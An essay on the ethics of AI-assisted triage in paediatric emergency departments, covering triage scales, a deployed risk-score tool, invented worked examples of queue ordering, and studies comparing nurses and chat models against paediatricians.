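# Ethics of AI-assisted triage in paediatric emergency departments: ordering the queue by risk score and the duty to override

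## How children are triaged and where a risk score enters

Triage means sorting patients by urgency when they arrive at an emergency department, before a doctor examines them. A nurse usually does this in a few minutes and assigns each patient a triage level, which in most systems runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Some hospitals also use software that computes a risk score from the details staff enter on arrival. The score estimates the probability that the patient will have a stated outcome, such as intensive care or admission, and the software converts it into a recommended triage level. Most published work on these tools concerns adults. Yet children account for about a quarter of emergency visits, according to *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*, a project page from AHRQ, the American federal agency for healthcare research.

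### From the desk to the first doctor

*The First Five Minutes* (2026), an article by the nurse practitioner Leah Hughes on the paediatric emergency medicine site Don't Forget the Bubbles, opens with a teaching case. On a crowded evening, a nurse in the twelfth hour of a shift calls in a two-year-old girl with fever and lethargy. The girl's heart rate is 160 and her temperature is 38.5 °C, but she is alert and holds on to her mother. The nurse gives her paracetamol, attributes her fast pulse to the fever, assigns a less urgent triage level and lets her wait in the playroom. Two hours later the girl deteriorates quickly and staff rush her to the resuscitation room, where a doctor apparently sees her for the first time.

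British departments work to a 15-minute target for triage. In that time the nurse asks about the main complaint and any medicines, takes basic observations, gives simple pain relief and judges how urgent the case is. The Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health asks for a fuller set of measurements for children: temperature, oxygen saturation, breathing rate, heart rate, capillary refill (how fast colour returns to pressed skin), blood pressure, consciousness and pain. Three of these eight measurements appear in Hughes's case.

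The triage level affects when the patient is seen, in what kind of room and by what kind of clinician, as AHRQ points out. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026) describe the usual American pattern in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*. Patients at levels 1 and 2 go straight to evaluation, those at levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast track, and those at level 3 take the ordinary route, with longer waits. A child with a cut lip may therefore leave for home before a feverish child at level 3 has seen a doctor.

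Most American departments assign levels with the Emergency Severity Index, for which the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) is the current manual. The index separates the top two levels by danger and the bottom three by expected workload. *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, a study in four Swiss hospitals, sets out its four decision points:

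- **A.** Does the patient need an immediate life-saving intervention? If so, level 1.
- **B.** Is this a patient who should not wait? If so, level 2.
- **C.** How many resources (laboratory tests, X-rays, intravenous fluids, a specialist's opinion) will the patient probably need? None means level 5 and one means level 4. Two or more lead on to D.
- **D.** Are the vital signs normal? If so, level 3. If not, the nurse must consider level 2.

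A doctor should see a level 2 patient within ten minutes, while patients at levels 3 to 5 can safely wait several hours, according to the review *Reliability and validity of triage systems in paediatric emergency care*. The most ethically important triage decision is therefore whether to assign a child to level 2 or level 3.

A nurse could follow every written rule of this scheme and still send Hughes's patient to the playroom. Lethargy is among the signs that put a patient at level 2, but the girl is alert when the nurse sees her, so the nurse must choose between her own observation and what is presumably the mother's account. If the nurse decides against level 2 and expects only a urine test, the resource count gives level 4 and the girl never reaches the vital-sign check. If the nurse expects two resources, the check applies, but the girl's heart rate of 160 does not exceed the limit for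 her age. *Pediatric Patients with Emergency Severity Index Level 2* quotes that limit, a rate above 160, from the previous version of the index. That version also placed children of 3 to 36 months at level 3 if they had a temperature above 39.0 °C and no obvious source of fever, but the girl's temperature is 38.5 °C.

The Manchester Triage System, common in Britain and much of Europe, bases urgency on the patient's signs rather than on a forecast of how many tests the patient will need. The nurse picks one of about fifty flowcharts according to the complaint, then reads down a list of signs from the most dangerous to the least. The first sign that the patient has determines the triage level and the target time for seeing a doctor.

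### Why children are harder to sort

A heart rate of 150 beats a minute is alarming in a resting adult but much less so in a feverish toddler. The older version of the Emergency Severity Index therefore set its danger threshold by age, at 180 beats a minute below three months, 160 up to three years, 140 up to eight years and 100 after that. The corresponding breathing rates were 50, 40, 30 and 20 breaths a minute. The Emergency Nurses Association's *List of updates to ESI Handbook* (2025) indicates that the current version also sets its high-risk vital signs by age band. These bands are rough, since the heart rate threshold drops by 20 beats on a child's third birthday even though the child's circulation is the same as the day before.

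Children can also look stable shortly before they collapse. When a child is losing fluid or fighting a severe infection, the heart beats faster and the blood vessels narrow to maintain blood pressure, which may fall only when the body can no longer compensate. Hughes calls deterioration in children rapid and subtle. A single set of measurements at the desk can miss it, which is a reason to repeat them in any child who waits.

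A two-year-old cannot describe chest pain as an adult can, so a parent gives the history. Gasparini, Gobbi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Child-Centred Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Emergency Medicine*, describe a three-way exchange in which the parent's health literacy, language and emotional state shape what the clinician learns. A parent also knows how the child normally behaves, which no monitor can show. The Swedish scale for children formally takes this knowledge into account. *A reliability study of the rapid emergency triage and treatment system* lists forty complaint algorithms, including one for "uncomfortable parents". The child's final priority is the higher of the complaint rating and the vital-sign rating, so normal vital signs cannot lower a high complaint rating.

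These difficulties seem to affect the triage levels that nurses assign. The review *Aspects of triage for infants* cites a five-site study of the Emergency Severity Index by Travers and colleagues, which found that levels were less consistent for babies under one than for older children, and less consistent for illness than for injury.

### Inside one deployed system

The system that Levin and colleagues describe went into three emergency departments of one American health system between May 2021 and April 2023. Levin works for Danaher, which owns Beckman Coulter, the system's maker. *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance* (Teeple, Smith and colleagues, 2023) gives further details of a version under its product name, TriageGO.

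Staff already record the inputs on arrival: age, sex, whether the patient came by ambulance, heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature, systolic blood pressure, the chief complaint, and the active medical problems in the electronic record. For Hughes's patient, these would be a few numbers and the word "fever". Levin and colleagues list no input for capillary refill, how the child looks, or what her mother thinks is wrong. A healthy two-year-old's problem list is likely to be empty, and an empty list is ambiguous. In the data that Teeple and colleagues used, a zero could mean either that the patient did not have a condition or that nobody had recorded it.

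Three separate models use these inputs, each to estimate the probability of one outcome. The outcomes are critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery within 12 hours of the decision on where the patient goes next, and admission to hospital. In the version that Teeple and colleagues studied, each model is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that developers fit to past visits. The trees' combined output is the estimate.

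The software then converts three probabilities into one level using cut-offs, the risk scores at which the recommended level changes. In the version that Teeple and colleagues studied, a risk of about 15% or more of either a critical outcome or an emergency procedure gives level 1, and lower cut-offs on the same two probabilities give level 2. The probability of admission only sorts the remaining patients among levels 3, 4 and 5, so a child who will almost certainly need a hospital bed, but probably not intensive care or an operation, gets a recommendation no more urgent than level 3. The developers fit the cut-offs to the spread of levels at each hospital, so the same child could get different recommendations at two hospitals.

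Within seconds, the nurse sees a recommended triage level and an explanation on the screen. The software bases the explanation on Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs according to how far each one pushed the estimate up or down, and puts the result into ordinary words. For the girl, it might list her heart rate as the main factor that raised the estimate. The explanation describes the model's calculation and is not a diagnosis, and it cannot include a sign for which the model has no input.

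The nurse may assign the recommended level or another one, but the distribution of levels still changed considerably after the software was introduced. Levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% of visits in the 180 days before to 35.4% in the 180 days after, while level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. By subtraction, levels 1 and 2 together fell from about 27% to 25%. A before-and-after comparison can't establish that the software caused all of this change, but it gives a rough sense of how many patients may have a different place in the queue because of it. Hinson (2023) reports in the magazine *ACEP Now* that at Johns Hopkins, where the tool began, its developers used it in place of the Emergency Severity Index starting in 2017.

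It is much less clear whether any of this applies to a two-year-old. Levin and colleagues give no ages and refer to an earlier paper for a description of their patients. Teeple and colleagues list people under 18 under "inclusion criteria", but the list is evidently one of exclusions, because it also contains people with missing vital signs and the patients' mean age was 45. Excluding people with missing vital signs also matters for small children, many of whom will not sit still for a blood-pressure cuff. A product listing, Avia's *Compare Products*, states that the paediatric application is the same except that the model "is adjusted for pediatric clinical presentations", but gives no data or age range. The detailed evidence on how this tool works is therefore about adults, and for children there is only a sales claim. Kaiser Permanente in California has planned a comparable tool for 21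 departments that treat both adults and children, and AHRQ reports that its developers intend to take children's data into account.

Language models can also assign triage levels. In *Improving Pediatric Emergency Department Triage with Modality Dropout*, Yang and Mitr (2026) combined a model that reads the chief complaint as text with one that reads the vital signs to assign a level from 1 to 5. They trained it to match the level recorded at triage, not what later happened to the patient, so such a model learns to reproduce triage mistakes too. The training data included only adult visits, and agreement with the recorded levels was far weaker on 5,581 visits by children. General-purpose chat models can assign levels without special training and give reasons in prose. INFORMS (2026), the American operations research society, describes one whose stated reasons matched those in the triage handbook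 in 90% of cases. The model writes these reasons along with its answer, whereas Shapley values are calculated on the model that made the prediction. Neither of these designs produces the probability of an outcome, so a department has no predicted risk to compare with later events and no cut-off to adjust.

### The terms, applied to 1,000 invented children

Suppose 1,000 children come to a department in a month and 20 of them turn out to be seriously ill, meaning they need intensive care or emergency surgery. The software gives each child one of three risk scores, and the hospital has set the cut-off for level 2 at 5%.

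| Risk score | Children | Seriously ill | Recommended level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 800 | 4 | 3, 4 or 5 (may wait) |
| 5% | 160 | 8 | 2 (see now) |
| 20% | 40 | 8 | 2 (see now) |

In one month, the software flags 200 children as urgent, including 16 of the 20 who are seriously ill. Its sensitivity, the share of seriously ill patients it flags, is 80%. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who turn out to be seriously ill, is 16 out of 200, or 8%. The positive predictive value is low because serious illness is rare, and it can be even lower in practice. Gasparini and colleagues cite an American study of 52,037 children's visits in which 0.3% of the children needed critical care, and only about one in a hundred of those the model flagged did.

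A risk score is calibrated when its predicted risks match the observed risks. The invented score is calibrated because 8 of the 160 children who scored 5% were seriously ill (5%), and the predicted and observed risks also match in the other two rows. If 16 of those 160 had been ill, the score would have understated their risk by half, even if it still ranked the children in the right order.

If the nurses accept every recommendation, four seriously ill children go to the waiting room. This is undertriage, a less urgent level than the patient's condition warrants. Overtriage is a more urgent level than the condition warrants. It may not apply to all 184 flagged children who were not seriously ill, because some may have been in severe pain or have needed a drug at once and then gone home well. Researchers judge what a condition warrants in different ways. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children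 Presenting to the Emergency Department*, a study of behavioural health visits, bases the level on the child's first vital signs, consciousness and pain, the medicines and other resources used, and where the child went next. *Undertriage in Older Emergency Department Patients* compares the nurse's level with one that two experts agreed on afterwards. The same child could count as undertriaged by the first method but not by the second.

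The table does not show the harm of delay, which is the expected damage to a patient from each further period of waiting. Two children may both score 5% even though an hour's wait would badly hurt one and make no difference to the other. Gasparini and colleagues write that triage "is not intended to predict patient outcomes", which is hard to reconcile with a tool that predicts them.

An override is a clinician's decision to assign a different level from the one the software recommends. It is upward if a nurse moves one of the 800 to level 2, and downward if she sends one of the 200 to wait. Deference means adopting the software's recommendation in place of one's own judgement. A nurse who had already chosen level 2 before the software recommended it agrees with the software but does not defer to it, though the record would look the same. A duty to override is an obligation, not just a permission,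 to depart from the recommendation under certain conditions. The nurses in the three departments were permitted to override, but Levin and colleagues mention no circumstances in which they were obliged to.

If such a tool had recommended level 4 for the girl with the heart rate of 160, two questions would arise, which the following sections address. The first is whether a department may let the score decide, wholly or in part, which child a doctor sees first. The second is when, and on what grounds, a nurse or doctor must override the score, given that the software is sometimes right when the clinician is wrong.

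## Deciding what the queue should be ordered by

A department must decide what the order of the queue is meant to achieve before it can decide how much weight to give a risk score. Writers on AI triage seldom discuss this. *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in emergency medicine for triage* (2025), a review of 27 articles, identifies privacy, bias, over-reliance on software, accountability and explainability as themes in the literature, but not the principle that should decide who goes first. Older work on the ethics of triage does discuss that principle, though rarely with children in mind.

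Suppose three children are waiting when one doctor becomes free. Child A is six and has a broken forearm. The arm is in a splint, the pain relief has worked, and he will probably stay overnight for an operation in the morning. Child B is two and has a fever. Her father found her hard to wake at home, but she is alert now. She will most likely go home, but there is a one-in-five chance that she has a serious infection. Child C is three and has a pulled elbow, a partial dislocation that hurts until someone slips the bone back, which takes a few minutes.

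| Child | Arrived | Chance of admission | Harm per hour if admission proves necessary | Expected harm per hour | Doctor's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (forearm) | second | 60% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 hour |
| B (fever) | third | 20% | 10 | 2.0 | 1 hour |
| C (elbow) | first | almost nil | – | 0.25 (pain) | 0.1 hour |

The harm units are invented too. They put pain, lasting injury and danger of death on one scale. A real scale like this would be contentious, because someone would have to decide how many hours of a sore elbow equal a small chance of brain damage. For simplicity, the example assumes that waiting does A and B no harm if they turn out not to need a bed.

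### Need, urgency, benefit and arrival

Few people would object to treating the neediest child first, but any of these three could be the neediest. A will probably use the most hospital care, B has the worst prospects without treatment if she has the infection, and C is in the most pain now. In *Emergency department triage*, Aacharya, Gastmans and Denier (2011) ask whether the worst-off are the neediest patients, the most urgent, those with the poorest prospects, or poor people who have nowhere else to go for care. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) write in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* that "there are no value-free medical criteria for allocation". A doctor can find out how ill each child is, but deciding whether present pain should take priority over future danger requires a moral judgement.

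Urgency is narrower than need. It is how soon harm will follow if nobody acts, and it clearly favours B. *Triage in Medicine, Part II* (Moskop and Iserson, 2007) treats urgency as the right basis for everyday emergency care. An ordinary department has the means to treat everyone eventually, so it can take the most urgent patient first without abandoning anybody. After a massive disaster it may not have the means, and triage officers may then turn to saving as many lives as they can.

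Ordering the queue by greatest benefit from early care usually gives the same result as ordering it by urgency, but the two can differ because urgency describes the child's condition and benefit depends on what the doctor can do about it. A baby with bronchiolitis, a viral chest infection, may be getting steadily worse, but an earlier visit from the doctor may change little if a nurse is already giving oxygen. Harm of delay measures this benefit directly and puts B first, with A and C far behind and almost level.

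First come, first served would give C, A, B. Aacharya and colleagues treat it as a natural expression of equality, because each patient's claim counts the same regardless of need, though they accept that it uses scarce resources poorly. Persad and colleagues doubt that it even treats people equally, since it favours those who hear about treatment sooner, travel faster and don't have to arrange time around a job or childcare. The objection is stronger for children, who have no control over any of this. A toddler whose parents own a car may arrive before one whose mother has to wait for a bus.

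Staff do not seem to follow arrival order strictly. *Who Is Next*, a study of a large Canadian hospital, found that within each of the middle and low triage levels, patients whom doctors later sent home had waited less, on average, than patients whom they admitted. Arrival time is still a reasonable tie-breaker between two children who stand to lose the same amount by waiting, because anyone in the room can check it.

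### Why the riskiest child may not be the one to see first

A score that predicts admission gives child A a 60% chance and child B a 20% chance, so A goes first. B then waits an hour, and the expected harm is 2.0 units. If B goes first, A waits the hour and the expected harm is 0.3 units. Ordering by the score is therefore almost seven times as harmful for this pair. Better calibration would not help, because both percentages may already be exactly right.

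The mistake lies in using one factor of a product as if it were the whole:

expected harm of delay = probability that the child is seriously ill × harm per hour if so

The score gives only the probability. Ordering by it alone is safe if each hour of waiting does roughly the same harm to every child, or if that harm rises with the probability. Neither is true in a children's emergency department. A child with a skin infection may need two days of antibiotics through a drip but lose very little by starting an hour later, whereas a child with a severe allergic reaction needs adrenaline within minutes and may well be home the next morning.

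### Treatment time and total harm

Moskop and Iserson think that utility, the greatest overall benefit for everyone affected, may be the most compelling justification for triage. Aacharya and colleagues add that the principle does not specify which benefits to maximise. Once a department has chosen a measure of harm, it can calculate which order minimises the total, and that order depends on how long the doctor will need to spend with each child.

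Take two children who are next to each other in the queue, *i* and *j*. Their expected harms per hour are *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ, and their treatment times are *t*ᵢ and *t*ⱼ. If *i* goes first, *j* waits an extra *t*ᵢ hours, which costs *h*ⱼ × *t*ᵢ. If *j* goes first, the cost is *h*ᵢ × *t*ⱼ. So *i* should go first whenever

*h*ᵢ / *t*ᵢ > *h*ⱼ / *t*ⱼ

Repeating the comparison for every pair of neighbours sorts the whole queue by harm per hour divided by treatment time, from highest to lowest. Queueing theorists call this the cμ rule, where *c* is the cost of keeping a job waiting and 1/μ is the time needed to serve it (*Whittle Indexability in Egalitarian Processor Sharing Systems*, 2017). C scores 0.25 / 0.1 = 2.5, B scores 2.0 and A scores 0.3, so the child with the sore elbow goes before the child who may have a serious infection. The total expected harm of each order, counting each child's wait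 until the doctor starts, is as follows.

| Queue ordered by | Order | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of admission | A, B, C | 2.50 |
| Arrival | C, A, B | 2.23 |
| Harm per hour | B, A, C | 0.80 |
| Harm per hour divided by treatment time | C, B, A | 0.53 |

Most of the improvement comes from moving B ahead of A. The order B, C, A would give 0.58, so moving C ahead of B lowers the figure by only another 0.05.

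Models of emergency departments give the rule some support. In *Complexity-Augmented Triage*, Saghafian, Hopp and colleagues (2014) combined mathematical analysis with simulation and found that adding an early estimate of each patient's complexity to the usual judgement of urgency lowered the risk of adverse events and shortened the average stay. They prove their ranking with the same kind of swap. These results are about modelled patients and depend on how well a nurse can guess the complexity of a case at the desk.

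The harm term is essential, and nurses who took the quick cases first would be leaving it out. *Patient Assignment and Prioritization for Multi-Stage Care with Reentrance* (2024) models a queue in which patients are sorted by the number of nurse visits they still need. If waiting is equally harmful for everyone, seeing the shortest cases first works better than seeing the longest first. If the harm from waiting rises with the number of visits, shortest-first does worse, and the gap widens as more patients arrive. Real departments are probably closer to the second case, because sick children often take longer to treat.

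Even the full rule has a weakness when there is more than one doctor. *On Learning the cμ Rule in Single and Parallel Server Networks* (2018) describes a system with two servers and two kinds of job, in which one kind ranks higher for both servers. The servers take a lower-ranking job only when fewer than two higher-ranking jobs are present. On a busy night, A could wait for hours under this rule, which is one reason departments also set limits on waiting. The rule also assumes that each hour of waiting does the same damage, but an untreated infection may do more in the third hour than in the first.

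### The claim of the most urgent child

B's father may reasonably ask why C, who has a sore arm, is going in before his daughter. Under the rule, C goes first because B would lose an expected 0.2 units by waiting six minutes, while C would lose 0.25 by waiting an hour behind B. But C's loss is certain, whereas B's depends on whether she has a serious infection. There is a four in five chance that she doesn't, in which case she loses nothing by waiting. If she does, she loses a full unit in those six minutes, four times what C would lose in an hour.

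The problem is clearer if ten children with pulled elbows, like C, are waiting. Each scores 2.5 against B's 2.0, so all ten go first and B waits an hour. Her wait causes 2.0 units of expected harm, which is still less than the 2.5 units that seeing her first would cause (0.25 for each of the ten). But if B is seriously ill, she suffers 10 units of harm, and no other child has been spared more than an hour's pain.

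People have long disagreed about whether small harms to many people can outweigh a large harm to one. Moskop and Iserson recount a case from the philosopher John Taurek, who imagined a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five others who each need a fifth. Taurek would toss a coin, because he reasoned that each person stands to lose one life and nobody suffers the combined loss. Frances Kamm replied that the world is worse if more people die, and that doctors should honour as many requests for life-saving care as they can.

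Neither position supports putting the ten elbows first. Taurek rejects the addition that the rule depends on. Kamm's reply is about choosing between saving more lives and saving fewer, and putting an elbow back does not save a life. Someone can agree with Kamm that numbers matter when the stakes are equal and still deny that enough sore arms would matter as much as one case of meningitis.

Moskop and Iserson also report an argument from Gerald Winslow, who borrows John Rawls's idea of people choosing rules without knowing their own place in society. Winslow thinks such people would above all want to lower their chance of the worst outcome, which is death. A parent who did not know whether her child would be A, B or C might well accept a longer wait with a sore elbow in exchange for protection in case her child was B. Moskop and Iserson object that Rawls meant his principles for the basic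 structure of society, not for decisions like triage, and that it is unclear which patients are the worst-off group. These are good objections to calling the argument Rawlsian, but I doubt that a parent would need Rawls's theory to want that protection.

A defender of the rule can offer a better argument than the sum alone. Over a childhood of visits, almost any child will be in C's position more often than B's, so every family can expect to do better if the department keeps to the rule. If 10 units an hour seems too little for an untreated infection, the department can raise the figure, and anything above 12.5 puts B ahead of C. This reply is reasonable, but it moves the moral decision into the harm scale, where families are much less likely to notice it.

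The reasonable compromise is to use harm per treatment time only among children who can safely wait, and never to let a run of quick cases delay a child who can't. In the example this does only slightly worse, with B, C, A coming to 0.58 against 0.53. It also seems to fit what people expect. The ethicist Robert Veatch, cited by Moskop and Iserson, thinks the American public is likely to favour the sickest patients even where professionals would save the largest number. A department can often avoid the conflict by sending C to a second clinician in a fast track. Where patients are treated can matter as much as the order they are seen in. Shryock (2026) reports a field trial with more than 11,000 patients at Mayo Clinic Arizona, in which a protocol for choosing where to treat people shortened the average stay by 11 minutes.

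### Whether a child's age should count

Two well-known arguments would make age a factor in allocating care. In *Intergenerational Equity*, Williams (1997) develops the idea of a fair innings, which holds that everyone is entitled to some normal span of healthy life. A person who dies at 25 has therefore been cheated in a way that a person who dies at 85 has not. Persad and colleagues start from a similar idea, but their "complete lives" system gives people aged roughly 15 to 40 the best chance of treatment and small children a lower one. They reason that adolescents have already received years of education and care and have formed plans that need a whole life to fulfil, whereas infants have not.

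If age alone decided the order, youngest-first would put B at the front, then C, then A. The complete-lives curve, which rises through childhood, would reverse this, putting the six-year-old with the broken arm (A) first and the feverish two-year-old (B) last. Not all critics of the complete-lives system object to favouring older children. According to *Standing By Our Principles*, a reply by Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2010), Kerstein and Bognar defend treating the sickest first but also rank adolescents above infants, for a different reason.

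Persad and colleagues designed their system for life-saving treatments that are always scarce, such as donor hearts, where giving one to this patient denies it to that one, so it would be unfair to hold this result against them. They say that applying the system to health care as a whole would be premature. They also list one advantage of treating the sickest first as being that it makes sense when scarcity is temporary, and a shortage of doctors at seven in the evening is temporary. Williams's argument has a similar limit, because he defines a fair innings by a person's whole lifetime and not their state at any one moment. An extra hour with a sore elbow will not shorten C's life, so the argument gives no reason to move C up or down the queue.

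The arguments apply again if a child could die from waiting, but even then age makes little difference between children. With a life expectancy of 82, a two-year-old would lose 80 years and a fourteen-year-old 68. That 15% difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of harm.

In a department that treats both adults and children, the choice of measure can change who is seen first. Suppose an hour's wait carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of death for a four-year-old girl who would otherwise live another 78 years, and a 5 in 1,000 risk for a 75-year-old man who would otherwise live another 12. The man goes first if the queue is ordered by risk of death, but the child goes first if it is ordered by expected years of life lost, because her expected loss is 0.078 years and his is 0.060. Anyone who accepts the fair-innings argument should be willing to put her first even though he is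 five times as likely to die from the delay.

*Systemising triage* (Meier, 2022) compared national COVID-19 guidelines, which disagreed on whether to favour younger patients for intensive care beds. The Australian and New Zealand guideline gave preference to patients who had lived through fewer stages of life, but only among those with similar clinical priority. The Belgian and Spanish guidelines rejected this, the Spanish one because it violates equal human dignity. If age is only a disputed tie-breaker when some patients will get no bed at all, it is a weak reason to make a sicker adult wait behind a child for a doctor who will be free within the hour. When ordering its queue, a department that treats both adults and children should consider the danger to each patient's life but not the years they have left.

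Age still matters as evidence about harm. Small children can deteriorate with little warning, so the same delay may be more dangerous for a toddler than for an adult. Aacharya and colleagues count stress, fear and the feeling of neglect among the harms of waiting, and a notice about waiting times can't reassure a frightened three-year-old. These considerations can move a child up the queue because they raise her expected harm per hour, and an adult with the same expected harm would have the same claim.

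### What the model learns to predict

Hospitals do not record how much harm a delay causes. Developers therefore train models to predict something hospitals do record, usually admission, intensive care or the triage level a nurse assigned, and this choice affects who waits.

Admissions are plentiful in the data, but they depend partly on the hospital. Doctors may admit a child because an operation is planned for the morning, because the family lives two hours away, or because they are worried about the child's safety at home. *Validating obstetric triage systems, what are we really measuring*, a study of triage for pregnant women, notes that factors after triage, such as the number of free beds, also affect outcomes. *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components*, a review confined to adults, raises the same concern about using admission and death to judge a triage scale. A model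 trained on admissions will learn some of these habits and apply them when ordering the queue.

The need for admission and the need for urgent care can differ widely in small children. *Performance characteristics of a local triage tool and internationally validated tools* covers 384 children under five in a Tanzanian city. Doctors admitted 39% of those whom the Manchester system placed at its least urgent level. For every scale in the study, the probability that an admitted child had a more urgent level than a child who went home was about 62 or 63%, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. Admission figures alone can't show whether the scales are poor or many of these children needed admission but not urgent care.

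Intensive care is a closer measure of danger, but it is rare. In the American study of children's visits that Gasparini and colleagues cite, 4.5% of visits ended in admission and only about 0.3% involved critical care. Using intensive care as the measure also leaves out most of the children whom nurses consider urgent. *Validity of the Paediatric Canadian Triage Acuity Scale in a Tertiary Hospital*, a study of a Portuguese children's emergency department, found that the top two triage levels included 89% of the children who went to intensive care, but only about 1% of the children at those levels went there. Many of the other 99% may still have needed prompt treatment, such as for an asthma attack, and recovered because they got it.

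If nurses have always rushed children with severe allergic reactions to a doctor, and nearly all of those children have recovered, the records will contain few bad outcomes for this group. A model trained on those records may give such children low risk scores and place them low in the queue, even though they did well because they were seen quickly.

A narrow target also delays patients who fall outside it. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) simulates a queue of brain scans in which software looks for a blocked artery and ignores bleeding around the brain. Patients with a blocked artery have their scans read sooner, which delays patients with a bleed. The average delay stays below about 15 minutes at the setting that saves the most time for blocked arteries, then grows to about 50 minutes as false alarms increase. The patients are simulated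 and the queue is for reading scans, but a triage model that predicts only intensive care would similarly delay a child with a twisted testicle, who needs surgery within hours but almost never needs intensive care.

Training on the nurse's triage level avoids some of these problems, since nurses do consider pain and time. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) comes close to the real task by asking language models to compare two patients at a time, but it marks their answers against the Emergency Severity Index level that the triage nurse gave. Because levels 3 to 5 of that index reflect expected workload, a model that matches the nurses perfectly will also sort most of the waiting room by workload. Patients who left before a doctor saw them are missing from the data, although the queue may have failed them. Kim and Fang (2026), in *CRS-Triage*, train on levels recorded for adults at the same Boston hospital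 and penalise undertriage more than overtriage. In setting that penalty, the developers judge whose harm counts for more before any department sees the tool.

Gasparini and colleagues' remark that triage is not intended to predict outcomes is easier to understand in this light. The obstetric study makes the same claim and gives the reason: triage exists to find patients with urgent conditions so that staff can treat them in time. That is right about the purpose. It doesn't follow that prediction has no place, because a nurse who takes B first is predicting what may happen if B waits. The trouble is that the usual score answers a different question:

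- risk score = probability of the outcome, given the care that similar patients received in the past
- harm of delay = expected harm if a doctor sees the child in an hour, minus expected harm if a doctor sees her now

*Comparing complaint-based triage scales and early warning scores for emergency department triage* acknowledges that the outcomes it uses reflect how severe an illness is more than how urgently the patient needs care.

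Estimating the difference from records is hard. Nurses send the sickest children in first, so a simple comparison would show the children who waited longest doing best. Specialists could instead agree on events that mark a need for early treatment. In the obstetric study, a panel of experts agreed on 31 outcome measures at three degrees of urgency. A paediatric list might include antibiotics given within an hour for suspected sepsis, though treatment records will miss children whose sepsis nobody suspected.

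Until someone builds and tests such a model, a department can use the score for the factor it estimates and ask clinicians to estimate the other. In B's case, the 20% comes from the software and the 10 from a paediatrician. Staff have no time to debate harm units at the desk, so the department would list in advance the complaints for which an hour's delay matters most, and give children with those complaints priority at a much lower risk than the rest. B would then go ahead of A, even if the score was right about both of them.

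## Testing the score against the triage nurse

Even for this limited purpose, a risk score is worth having only if it improves on what nurses do without it. Nurses often give children the wrong triage level, but the measured error rate depends heavily on who decides what the right level was.

### How often nurses choose the wrong level

*Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (Sax et al., 2024) reports the largest count, covering 1,016,816 visits by children to Kaiser Permanente's 21 emergency departments in Northern California between 2016 and 2020. By its measure, nurses chose the correct level in 34.1% of visits, overtriaged the child in 58.5% and undertriaged the child in 7.4%. There were 75,413 undertriaged visits, or about two a day in each department.

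Sax and colleagues could not review a million visits by hand, so they used an algorithm to classify each one, with separate operational measures for each level of the Emergency Severity Index. An algorithm like this compares the nurse's decision with what the hospital recorded later. Suppose a nurse puts a vomiting toddler at level 3 because she expects him to need blood tests and a drip. If he keeps down some juice and goes home without either, the algorithm would probably count him as overtriaged, although level 3 may have been a sensible choice at the desk. Much of the 58.5% overtriage probably consists of cases like this, since Sax and colleagues think the way to reduce it is to recognise more accurately which children are not very ill and will need few resources. Their count also excludes children who left before seeing a doctor, some of whom may have gone home because their triage level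 meant a long wait.

After adjustment for other characteristics, undertriage was more common among Asian, Black and Hispanic children, and those of other races, than among White children. It was also more common among boys, children with other illnesses and children who arrived by ambulance. The last two groups are more likely to be seriously ill, so there are more chances to undertriage them, but this explains the racial differences less well. Children of six and over were undertriaged more often than younger ones, perhaps because nurses are more cautious with a child who can't say what is wrong. A model trained on these nurses' decisions could learn the racial differences too, which is one reason departments need bias audits.

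The Californian nurses were using version 4 of the index, and version 5 came out after the study ended. There is much less data on children triaged with version 5. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic, 2026) provides some from an Istanbul hospital where staff had trained on that version. Nurses there gave the same level as a paediatrician to 53.1% of 1,505 children, a less urgent level to 34.5% and a more urgent level to 12.4%.

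In California, nurses overtriaged almost eight children for every one they undertriaged, whereas in Istanbul they undertriaged nearly three for every one they overtriaged. This difference can't be attributed to the new version, because the hospitals, the patients and the standard for judging the nurses also differed. The Californian algorithm relied on records of the visit, while the Istanbul paediatricians looked at the child. A developer who wants to show that a model beats the nurses can therefore choose between two very different sets of results for nurses.

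### Two chat models in Istanbul

Aygun and colleagues also tested two general-purpose chat models on the same children, aged one month to 17 years. A nurse with at least two years' experience first assigned each child a triage level. A paediatrician who did not know the nurse's choice then assigned a level within 15 to 30 minutes of the child's arrival, without laboratory results or scans. Later that day, the researchers gave ChatGPT 4o and Grok 3 a short summary of each case, with the child's age, sex, complaint, chronic illnesses and vital signs, and asked for a level. The paediatricians put 129 children at level 2 and none at level 1.

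| Compared with the paediatrician | Nurses | ChatGPT 4o | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same level | 53.1% | 76.1% | 47.0% |
| Less urgent (undertriage) | 34.5% | 14.8% | 16.6% |
| More urgent (overtriage) | 12.4% | 9.1% | 36.3% |
| Urgent children recognised, out of 129 | 48 | 107 | 126 |

Grok 3's ratings matched the paediatricians' least often, but it missed only three of the urgent children because it rated so many children as urgent. Its positive predictive value was 37.2%, so it must have flagged about 340 children to catch 126 urgent ones. ChatGPT 4o missed 22 urgent children, compared with 81 for the nurses, and it overtriaged less than they did.

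This striking result is hard to apply to a working triage desk. Nurses choose a level with a queue in front of them, whereas the researchers prepared each summary in a standard format and submitted it after the examination. They also dropped cases in which a model gave an unclear answer or more than one, though a nurse would have to deal with such an answer. They asked each model only once per child, so nobody knows how often it would have given a different answer if asked again. The version of ChatGPT dated from May 2024, and a newer model could do better or worse.

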